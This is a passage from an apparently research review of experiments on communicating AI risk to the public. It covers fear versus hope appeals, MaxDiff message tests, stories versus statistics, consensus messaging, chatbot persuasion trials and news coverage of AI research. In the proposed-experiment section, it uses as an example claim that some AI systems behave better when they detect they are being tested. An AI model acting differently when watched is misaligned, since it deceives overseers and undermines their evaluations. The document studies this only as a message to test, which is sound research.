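The list of three events comes close to measuring awareness in the strict sense, because participants had to think of AI themselves. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants listed AI in December 2022, and 12.3% did in the Existential Risk Observatory's second round in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but the increase is 78%. The rise may well reflect the coverage that followed ChatGPT's release, as the Observatory suggests. But the second round had only American participants, so some of the rise could be a difference between countries.

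After the news item, an average of 40% of participants in the first round added AI to their list or moved it higher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has just read that AI could cause extinction, and is then asked again what could cause extinction, can write "AI" without believing it. The Observatory also counted how many people had raised their estimate of the probability of extinction, but it treated lower estimates, like unchanged ones, as no effect. In AI Impacts' large poll, a sizeable minority lowered their estimates.

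For the second round, the Observatory tested seven items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each item.

| News item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |

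The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more effective. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups, and the Fox items raised concern least. The estimates of extinction fit this conclusion less well. On that measure, the Fox video did as well as The Economist, and two Time articles came first and nearly last. The first-placed article was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. An item's argument may therefore matter at least as much as its publisher. The ranking is also uncertain because each item had 50 participants, and a share of 50% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

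The sample may also understate the effect of Fox News. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and a commenter on the first study noted that 74% of Prolific users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Conservative readers might respond more strongly to Fox than to The Economist.

Format is just as hard to separate from content. In the first round, videos raised the estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. In the second, the Fox video raised the estimate of extinction more than the Fox article did, but raised concern slightly less. The most effective video was the CNN clip from the first round. One commenter attributed its effect to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose warning it featured. Another replied that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mainly about Hawking had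 no unusual effect. Longer articles also tended to have larger effects. A researcher could separate format from content by giving one group a video and another its transcript.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Campaigners usually care less about what people estimate than about what they will support. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for her master's degree at Oxford. She wrote three articles warning that AI was advancing fast and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One dwelt only on the dangers, another stressed promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope. A control group got none of the three.

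The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fear article, 9% gave existential risk from AI the top rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The fear article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in AI development.

The order was different for regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines, and average support was highest after the hopeful one. But the differences between the articles' effects were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that hope works better than fear here. An automatic summary posted under Johanna's account left this out and said that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

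Johanna's explanation is that people support regulation when they are afraid and also when they think it would work. Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible. This explanation is plausible, but she only controlled which article people read, so their belief that regulation would work may not have caused their support for it. People who already favoured regulation may have been readier to call it effective. She also used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts could have affected the results. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

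### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take a much firmer position, arguing that campaigns about human extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigners should start with harms close to everyday life. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State.

In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used a polling method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A participant sees four messages chosen at random and picks the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each person did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times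 per person. In its simplest form, the score is:

score = (times picked as most likely − times picked as least likely) ÷ times shown

The jobs theme ranked first, and the three messages about children also did well, with little difference between them. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

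MaxDiff makes respondents choose between messages, which Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales don't, so it suits a campaign with room for one slogan. But each question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores across all messages sum to zero. One theme has to come first and another last, however persuasive the six are. The test also had no control group, so it can't show whether any of the messages increased concern or willingness to act.

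Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly mostly because of one message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality. Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Different messages about extinction might likewise have scored better or worse.

The participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and Battiston and colleagues found that far more people say they will sign a petition than actually do. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the subject with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a further reason for doubt on that topic.

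### Three explanations for the poor result

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail. They concede that applying these ideas to AI is "inferential", because nobody has tested them directly on that topic.

Their first reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people cling to their existing view of the world and play down the threat. If this effect were strong for AI, warnings about extinction would lower perceived risk or leave it unchanged. But Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's fear article both raised it relative to control groups. Trippenbach and colleagues' own ranking is also evidence against the theory, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality and mental health. Messages about children did well too, although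 focus groups kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves. It could still be true, as a weaker version of the theory, that people accept the risk is real and then do nothing about it. To test that, researchers would have to observe what people do after reading.

Their second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling, which would make it hard to believe a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Alexander's readers were indeed most doubtful that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year. But the message test didn't vary how the messages described growth, so it provides no evidence about this bias.

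The third is the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when it relates to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child but has no experience of an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues add that vivid cases come easily to mind and so seem common. They point out that online searches for AI suicide rose while searches for AI extinction stayed low. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* also found that stories about individual victims raised concern more than statistics did.

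*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of personal relevance directly, though on subjects other than AI threats. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack that disables satellites. Some participants used an AI writing tool to write about how the event would affect their own lives. Others read an expert-written story on the same issue, and a third group used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

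| Effect of writing about one's own life (standard deviations) | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

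A personal story made the risk feel closer in both experiments, which supports part of the third explanation. But the effect on policy attitudes was large for satellites and small for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that science funding divides people more by party, although they also changed the questions between the experiments. Their results also suggest that an unfamiliar disaster need not remain abstract. Few participants can have lived through an attack on satellites, yet about six minutes of writing made it feel relevant to them. It may be harder to make extinction feel relevant, but it is too early to say that it can't be done.

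The experiments don't contradict the message test, because they measure different outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi measured how people rate a risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which of several messages people think would move them to act. Someone could read five headlines about extinction, rate the danger a point higher, and still pick the message about jobs as the one that would get them to sign a petition.

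Neither result shows which message would lead to better policy. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, nonetheless concludes that a focus on everyday harms "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The full paper is more cautious. It describes how anger over chatbots and suicide might lead to compulsory safety testing and independent audits that would also reduce catastrophic risks. But Trippenbach and colleagues add that such campaigns could win age limits for chatbots and go no further.

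### Who ran the tests, and what participants could guess

Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. The purpose was easy to guess in most of these tests, because people read a warning about AI and then answered questions about its dangers. How much this matters depends on what the researchers compared.

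| Test | Who ran or paid for it | What the readers' answers were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | University of Zurich political scientists | People who saw no headlines |
| Science Communication experiment | Georgia State University paid | People who read only a definition of AI |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | US National Science Foundation and South Korea's science ministry paid | The same people's earlier answers |
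| Existential Risk Observatory | The Observatory, an advocacy group | The same people's earlier answers |
| Johanna | Lightspeed Grants paid | People who got no article, and readers of the other two |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations | Choices between messages |

The Observatory's design is the most exposed to this problem because participants answered the same questions before and after a warning. Hou and colleagues reported only the change among "Doomsday" readers. They could have reduced the problem by subtracting the change among people who read the neutral packets, which they already had data on.

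A comparison between two groups is more reliable when both can guess the study's aim equally well. All of Johanna's readers could tell that the article was meant to make them take AI risk seriously, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain why fear raised perceived risk more than hope did. That wish could explain some of the gap between any of her articles and the control group. Ashkinaze and colleagues included the expert-written story so that they could compare groups that were equally able to guess the aim.

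One of Hoes and Gilardi's results suggests that participants weren't merely trying to please the researchers. In February, the headlines about existential risk also made participants rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, which those headlines hadn't mentioned. Someone trying to please the researchers had no obvious reason to raise that rating. A general feeling that AI is dangerous would explain it better. Alexander similarly suspected that his essays had changed people's overall attitude.

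The advocacy groups also had a stake in the results. The Observatory aims to raise awareness of extinction risk, and one of its scoring rules counted a fall in someone's estimate as no effect. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to show that campaigns should begin with everyday harms, and the people who wrote the 18 messages already agreed. These interests don't make the data wrong, but a test of messages written by campaigners on both sides would be more convincing.

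## Experiments comparing research evidence with stories and expert agreement

Experiments with essays, headlines and slogans compare a warning with no warning, or one warning with another. Testing whether research makes a warning more persuasive would require keeping the claim the same and changing only whether a study supports it. A limited search in October 2026 found no such experiment on AI risk, although one may exist. The nearest experiments compare statistics with stories, scientists with journalists, or a statement of expert agreement with no such statement. They suggest that evidence can change beliefs, often only slightly, and that it has no particular advantage in getting people to act.

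### One victim or many

Tabi Ward's honours thesis compared statistics with stories about AI risk. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and her colleagues wrote short texts about dangers such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one text.

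Concern rose after every text. It ended up 0.06 higher among people who had read about a single victim (*p* = 0.016). The summary doesn't give the length of the rating scale, but 0.06 is small whether it is in scale points or standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, are less likely to have affected the comparison between the two versions than the overall rise.

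Participants also rated how vivid their text was. Ward's team used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. About 0.04 of the 0.06 passed through vividness, and the remaining 0.02 could easily have been chance. A caption in the summary describes the single-victim stories as seeming less vivid, but this is probably a labelling mistake because it contradicts both the text and the analysis. A bigger weakness is that participants judged vividness themselves, and someone frightened by a story may call it vivid for that reason. Blondé and Girandola (2016) also reviewed many experiments on vividness and found that its effects varied with how well people remembered the message and how much they thought about it.

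The most compelling text described one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only invented case; the others came from news reports. If readers had cared a great deal about documentation, the invented death should have been less compelling. But a nerve agent is more frightening than a deepfake, and that may have outweighed any doubts about whether the event had happened. To separate the effect of documentation from that of fear, Ward's team would have needed to present the same incident as real to some people and as invented to others.

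### Why reviews of statistics and stories disagree

Communication researchers have compared statistics and stories for decades, mostly on health and other subjects unrelated to AI. They call numbers about many cases "statistical evidence" and the story of one case "narrative evidence". Several have conducted meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect.

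Stories persuade people. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs consistent with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. With groups of equal size, these correspond to differences of about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations. These figures don't show whether stories persuade people more than statistics do.

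Reviews comparing statistics with stories have reached different conclusions. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health campaigns, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a review of 61 papers, found that stories were more persuasive when the subject engaged people's emotions, for instance because a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally, while statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, unrelated to health or affected somebody else.

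Both reviews could be right, because one sorts experiments by what the researchers measured and the other by what the message was about. They could also be describing the same pattern in two ways. If researchers tend to measure intentions when they study frightening health threats, and beliefs when they study milder subjects, the apparent advantage of stories could come from either the outcome measured or the severity of the threat. An experiment that measured both beliefs and intentions, for both a mild and a severe threat, could separate the two explanations.

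The two reviews lead to different advice for a campaigner who wants people to believe that AI threatens jobs. The 2015 review supports using statistics, while the review by Freling and colleagues suggests that the choice depends on whether readers fear for their own jobs. Ward's result fits Freling and colleagues slightly better, since her stories beat statistics on concern, which is closer to a belief than to an intention. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues offers a small counterexample to both reviews, because a first-person account of an AI therapist did badly as a call to action. However, one story can fail for many reasons, and nobody tested a statistical version of that message.

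These reviews also don't separate the effect of statistics from the effect of studies. A number in a leaflet counts as statistical evidence even if nobody explains where it came from. Someone who believes it may trust the leaflet or may be impressed by a precise figure.

### The same finding from a scientist or a journalist

If research persuades people because they trust scientists, a message should be more persuasive when it comes from a scientist. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this on 2,142 American adults in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Four groups read a short text, from either a scientist or a news outlet, that stressed either the energy AI consumes or the energy it can save. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5,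 and the table shows how far each text moved people from it.

| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |

The content moved people's ratings by 10% to 15% of the scale, but the source made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source affected only one, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many tests, that result could be a false positive. However, the study could have missed a modest difference. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 430 people, and comparing two groups that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more.

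Both versions presented research findings, one through a scientist and the other through a news outlet reporting what scientists had found, so the experiment can't show what research adds to a claim made without it. It does suggest that an accurate news report of a study is about as persuasive as hearing from the scientist.

The messages about energy use also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by 10.5 points, although the text was only about the environment. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction had a similar spillover. After the energy messages, support for environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points, less than 3% of the scale. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the direction they had predicted (*p* = 0.027). An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.054, just over the usual threshold of 0.05.

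Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment in China that compared more sources. For 40 seconds, 635 adults each viewed a mock post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post was attributed to scientists, AI companies, the government, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. The published description gives the design but not the results. With about 106 people per source, Zhang could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.38 standard deviations between two sources, far larger than Brodeur's results suggest.

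### When experts agree

A consensus message states the conclusion of a whole field instead of a single study. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Supporters of consensus messages rely on the gateway belief model. In this model, the message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe the claim and worry about it, which then increases their support for action.

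In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024, researchers tested a message about this consensus on 10,527 people. Before reading it, 72% underestimated the consensus, and the average estimate was 12 points too low. The message's effects became much smaller with each step of the model.

| Outcome | Effect of the consensus message (standard deviations) |
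|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.1 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, so most participants who learned what scientists think changed their beliefs very little. Adding that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis didn't make the message more effective. The message had more effect on people who had underestimated the consensus or hadn't heard the message before, including people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists. This suggests that evidence doesn't always harden opposition. However, the participants were volunteers and 68% had degrees, so a typical population might respond differently.

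One study has tested the model on AI, using a hopeful message. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on whether messages about expert agreement increase support for beneficial uses of AI. The messages raised perceived agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. These were associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to spread the word. The reported effects were indirect, through those intermediate steps, so they have the same weakness as Ward's vividness result. The experiments don't show that a consensus message about danger would raise concern.

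Such a message would also be harder to write, because AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Research on climate change gives some idea of how a lower level of expert agreement might affect belief. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans how strongly they would believe in human-caused climate change if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists accepted it. On average, belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each extra percentage point of agreement. In a separate sample of 521 people, it rose by 0.46 points.

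If beliefs about AI risk responded the same way, telling people that 75% of experts accept a risk would raise belief by 6 points more than telling them that 50% do. But participants in this experiment saw all five percentages, so they could tell that the percentage was supposed to matter. People who read one figure in a news article have nothing to compare it with, and may take 50% as a sign that nobody knows. In AI Impacts' polls, the appeal to expert opinion quoted a low figure and did poorly. A consensus message might work better with a narrower claim that more researchers accept, such as that current AI systems make errors their developers can't predict.

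Orchinik and colleagues also found that higher agreement made scientists who accept climate change seem more skilled but also more biased. Near-unanimity can look like the result of good science or of pressure to conform. When the agreement figure rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Some of these drops will be random variation, since people rarely give the same answer twice. But participants who came to see the scientists as more skilled were less likely to lower their belief, which suggests that the drops weren't all random.

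### Showing how the research was done

Explaining scientists' methods might make a consensus message more effective, if the message works partly through trust in scientists. Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the history and foundations of climate science, which didn't mention how likely human-caused climate change was. Averaged over the five levels of agreement, those participants' belief was 2.4 points higher than the control group's. A paragraph about the institutions that limit bias among climate scientists had a less certain effect.

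*Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, a doctoral dissertation (Kim, 2025), comes closer to isolating what a study contributes. In an experiment with 1,435 people, some read an article about the effects of climate change on Miami that explained in detail how scientists had reached their conclusions. Others read an article that relied mainly on the experts' authority. Explaining the science made people accept the message more readily but didn't increase their support for climate policy. Kim's analysis suggests that the explanation worked mainly by reducing people's sense that someone was trying to tell them what to think.

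Both articles in Kim's experiment had scientific backing, so the experiment compared showing readers the research with asking them to trust it. Scientists face that choice when they write a press release, but journalists may make it for them, because an account of methods is easy to cut when space is short. The lack of a policy effect is less certain than the effect on acceptance. If the five groups were of equal size, about 570 people read each kind of article, and a comparison that size would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.17 standard deviations. Even the consensus message's effect on beliefs was smaller than that.

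### Facts in conversation with an AI

The largest experiments on whether information persuades people had chatbots do the persuading. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the models a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or giving facts and evidence.

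Chatbots told to give facts and evidence were the most persuasive. They moved opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts, and some strategies did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Ward's finding in favour of stories may not contradict this, because Ward compared single texts and measured concern about a danger. A chatbot can also answer a person's particular objection with a new fact, which a fixed text can't do.

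However, a checkable claim may be false, and even a true one may not come from a study. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to cause the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. But participants could hardly have checked 25 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. A good study may therefore have little advantage over a list of plausible statements until somebody checks the claims.

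A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Alexander's readers changed less at first, but a larger share of their change lasted.

A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured what people did as well as what they thought. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and real petitions for causes that included nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with an AI conversation about something neutral.

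Facts changed people's opinions of the petition more than other strategies did, but they had no such advantage in getting people to sign.

| Effect of the conversation | Told to give facts about the issue | Told to use other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment (standard deviations) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Signing, first experiment (percentage points) | 12 | 13 |
| Signing, second experiment (percentage points) | 16 | 20 |

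Facts substantially increased signing, but the other strategies in the second experiment, including stirring emotions and helping people plan when and how to act, increased it more. How much people said they had learned predicted how far their opinions would shift, but not whether they would sign.

In these petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the correlation was 0.05. With so few points, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. One possible reason for a weak link is that, in a separate analysis, conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause but raised signing mostly among people who already did. Someone who already supports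 nuclear disarmament, for example, may only need a reminder to sign, even if they learn nothing new.

This agrees with the 2015 review, which found that statistics had more influence on beliefs, while stories had more on intentions. It also fits the gap that Battiston and colleagues found between what people say they will sign and what they actually sign. Neither set of chatbot trials tested AI risk, and in the petition trials participants were paid to take part and signing took very little effort. On this evidence, a study could convince people that AI is dangerous and barely change how many of them act on it.

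### The missing experiment

In AI experiments, Hou and colleagues varied the wording of a message, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the kind of danger. Researchers in other fields have tested the effect of evidence more directly. In *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020) reviewed randomised experiments on telling people about evidence that a policy works, a method that had produced mixed results. A similar experiment on AI risk would be easy to design.

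Suppose the claim is that some AI systems behave better when they detect that someone is testing them. The first four groups below would all read that claim in the same words and from the same source.

| Group | What accompanies the claim |
|---|---|
| Claim only | Neutral background on AI |
| Argument | Reasons to expect such behaviour |
| Study | How researchers tested for it and what they found |
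| Story | One incident in which it happened |
| Control | No claim, only a text on another subject |

Comparing the study group with the claim-only group would show what research adds. Comparing the study group with the argument group would show whether research has more effect than reasoning, which matters to someone deciding whether to run a study or write an essay. The texts would need to be equally long and confident, because the account of a study could otherwise have more effect just by being more detailed. The experimenters should also use several claims, each with a real study behind it. With only one, they couldn't tell whether participants had responded to research in general or to that particular study.

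The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the experiment's power, its chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. A difference of 0.1 requires 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. The five groups would need about 7,850 people in total, fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

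| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 |
| 0.04 | 9,800 |

A difference of 0.1 is a reasonable target because it is at the upper end of the climate consensus message's effects on beliefs. The experimenters could save money by measuring concern before the reading as well as after. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the number of participants needed falls by about half, to 800 per group. However, the first question may influence the second answer. The experimenters could check for this, as Alexander did, by asking only half the sample beforehand.

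Finding out whether the effect lasts would be much more expensive. If 40% of a 0.1 difference survives for a month, as in the chatbot trials, the experimenters would need 9,800 people per group at the follow-up to detect the remaining 0.04. Many participants might also drop out, since only about a quarter of Battiston and colleagues' respondents answered their second survey. Measuring petition signatures would also require large groups because so few people sign. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% would take about 5,300 people per group. A more common action, such as clicking a link to read the study, would be easier to measure, since detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take only about 350 people per group.

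## How academic studies reach the news

Outside experiments, few studies reach the public, because journalists don't cover the great majority of them. Journalists also tend to quote the same few researchers, many of whom have ties to AI companies. A press officer may make a finding sound stronger than it was before journalists report it.

### How few papers get noticed

*Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024) reports that, by February 2023, news outlets had mentioned 7.5% of the medical journal articles from 2021 that were free to read online. The share was about 3% to 4% for free papers in the physical and mathematical sciences, and mostly below 2% in engineering and technology. The study has no separate category for AI, but most AI papers are closer to engineering and mathematics than to medicine. Free engineering papers averaged nearly four times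 as many news mentions as those behind a paywall. Well-funded researchers may be more likely both to publish openly and to have a good press office, so this difference doesn't show that free access caused the extra coverage.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) covers about 77,000 AI papers from journals and conferences between 2012 and 2021. Färber and Tampakis searched for these papers in the database of Altmetric, a company that tracks online mentions of research. Only about 17% had an entry, and an entry can mean no more than a few social media posts.

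Across science as a whole, both mainstream and social media favour papers that other scientists cite heavily, according to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025). This was true even of coverage in the year of publication, when few citations had accumulated. Journalists may have recognised important work early, or their coverage may have helped to make it well known. Both kinds of media also favour novel papers, mainstream media more strongly. A study that confirms a previously reported danger is therefore at a disadvantage in getting coverage, even though it makes the warning more reliable.

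Germany's Science Media Center collects scientists' comments on new papers for journalists to use. *On the Alignment of Post-Publication Reviews & Bibliometric and Altmetric Impact* (2025) compares 521 of these papers and reports that those the scientists assessed more favorably had more news mentions. The comments may have caused some of the difference, since they were meant for journalists.

### Why average attention misleads

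Altmetric gives each paper a score for the online attention it receives. The score rises with the number of people who mention the paper, counting only one mention per person from each source. A newspaper article adds more than a blog post, which adds more than a tweet. The score also depends on who is posting, so a doctor who shares a study with other doctors adds more than a journal's automated account. The score is therefore not a count of news stories, and a paper can get a high score from people criticising it.

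Färber and Tampakis compared the scores of AI papers by where their authors worked.

| Authors' employers | Papers with a score | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 12,639 | 11.97 | 3 | 3,362 |
| Companies only | 294 | 28.62 | 3 | 3,051 |
| Both | 709 | 12.88 | 3 | 661 |

On average, company papers received more than twice as much attention as university papers. But the median, the score of the paper in the middle of each group, was 3 in all three, which suggests a few social media posts and no newspaper coverage. The averages differ so much because a few papers took most of the attention. The 294 company papers had a combined score of about 8,414, and a single paper contributed 3,051 of that, or 36%. Without it, the company average would be:

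(294 × 28.62 − 3,051) ÷ 293 ≈ 18.3

Leaving out the top university paper lowers the universities' average only from 12.0 to 11.7, because 12,638 other papers remain. One paper therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between companies and universities.

Company papers still ranked significantly higher than university papers when Färber and Tampakis ranked them by score, which prevents a single huge value from dominating, so some of the advantage is real. Papers written jointly by companies and universities did about as well as company papers, although their average was much lower. Company papers were also slightly more likely to have an entry at all, at roughly 20% compared with 18%. Company authorship seems to improve a paper's chances a little, but the biggest successes are too rare to support many conclusions about companies in general.

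These figures end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and cover only journal and conference papers, not the blog posts in which companies announce much of their work.

### Whom journalists quote

In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism analysed how British news outlets covered AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's then director (Nielsen, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*). Of the sources in those articles, 33% came from industry and about 17% were academics.

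The Reuters Institute's December 2019 factsheet, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, searched 114 major news outlets, going back to 1980, for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Ten people accounted for 77% of the mentions in Britain, and ten accounted for 70% in the United States. More than half of the academics in each country had never appeared.

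The most prominent academics often had ties to industry. Academics with an industry affiliation made up 16% of the sample but received 65% of the news mentions and 18% of the academic citations. They received about 35 times as many mentions as other academics in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, according to a statistical model whose estimates were very uncertain. Companies' large press offices may explain part of this gap. Companies also recruit well-known academics, so some may have been famous before they were hired.

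Journalists' habits make the concentration worse. One journalist told the researchers that reporters stick, perhaps for too long, with sources who speak well. A tabloid reporter described reworking quotes from other outlets' articles, so one appearance can lead to several more.

The Reuters Institute found no relationship between how often an academic was cited and how often the news mentioned them. This seems to conflict with the finding that the media favour highly cited papers. However, everyone in the sample was already among the most cited people in the field, which leaves less room for citations to make a difference. The researchers also counted mentions of people rather than papers, and a journalist may call a famous academic to comment on someone else's study.

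Industry's share was larger in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, with academics, officials, campaigners and everyone else making up the rest. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", while others described people from technology companies as AI experts. Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained. The two studies also covered different countries and counted sources differently, so they don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024.

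Academics look less marginal in a count of articles that cite them than in a count of people quoted. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles on AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. About 75% cited someone from a company, and 64% cited a researcher or other technical expert who didn't work for one. Only eight articles cited an activist. Experts from outside companies can appear in most articles and still be a minority of the people quoted, because an article can quote two executives and one professor.

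Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers developing the product as having a stake, since a professor may also want a project to look successful.

| People cited | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
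| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The choice of sources may have changed an article's tone, but the article's subject could explain both. A reporter covering a product launch calls the people who made the product and probably has good news to report, while one investigating a biased algorithm calls its critics. The newspaper mattered too. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised costs, usually because the journalist added criticism, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

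### Which risks get covered

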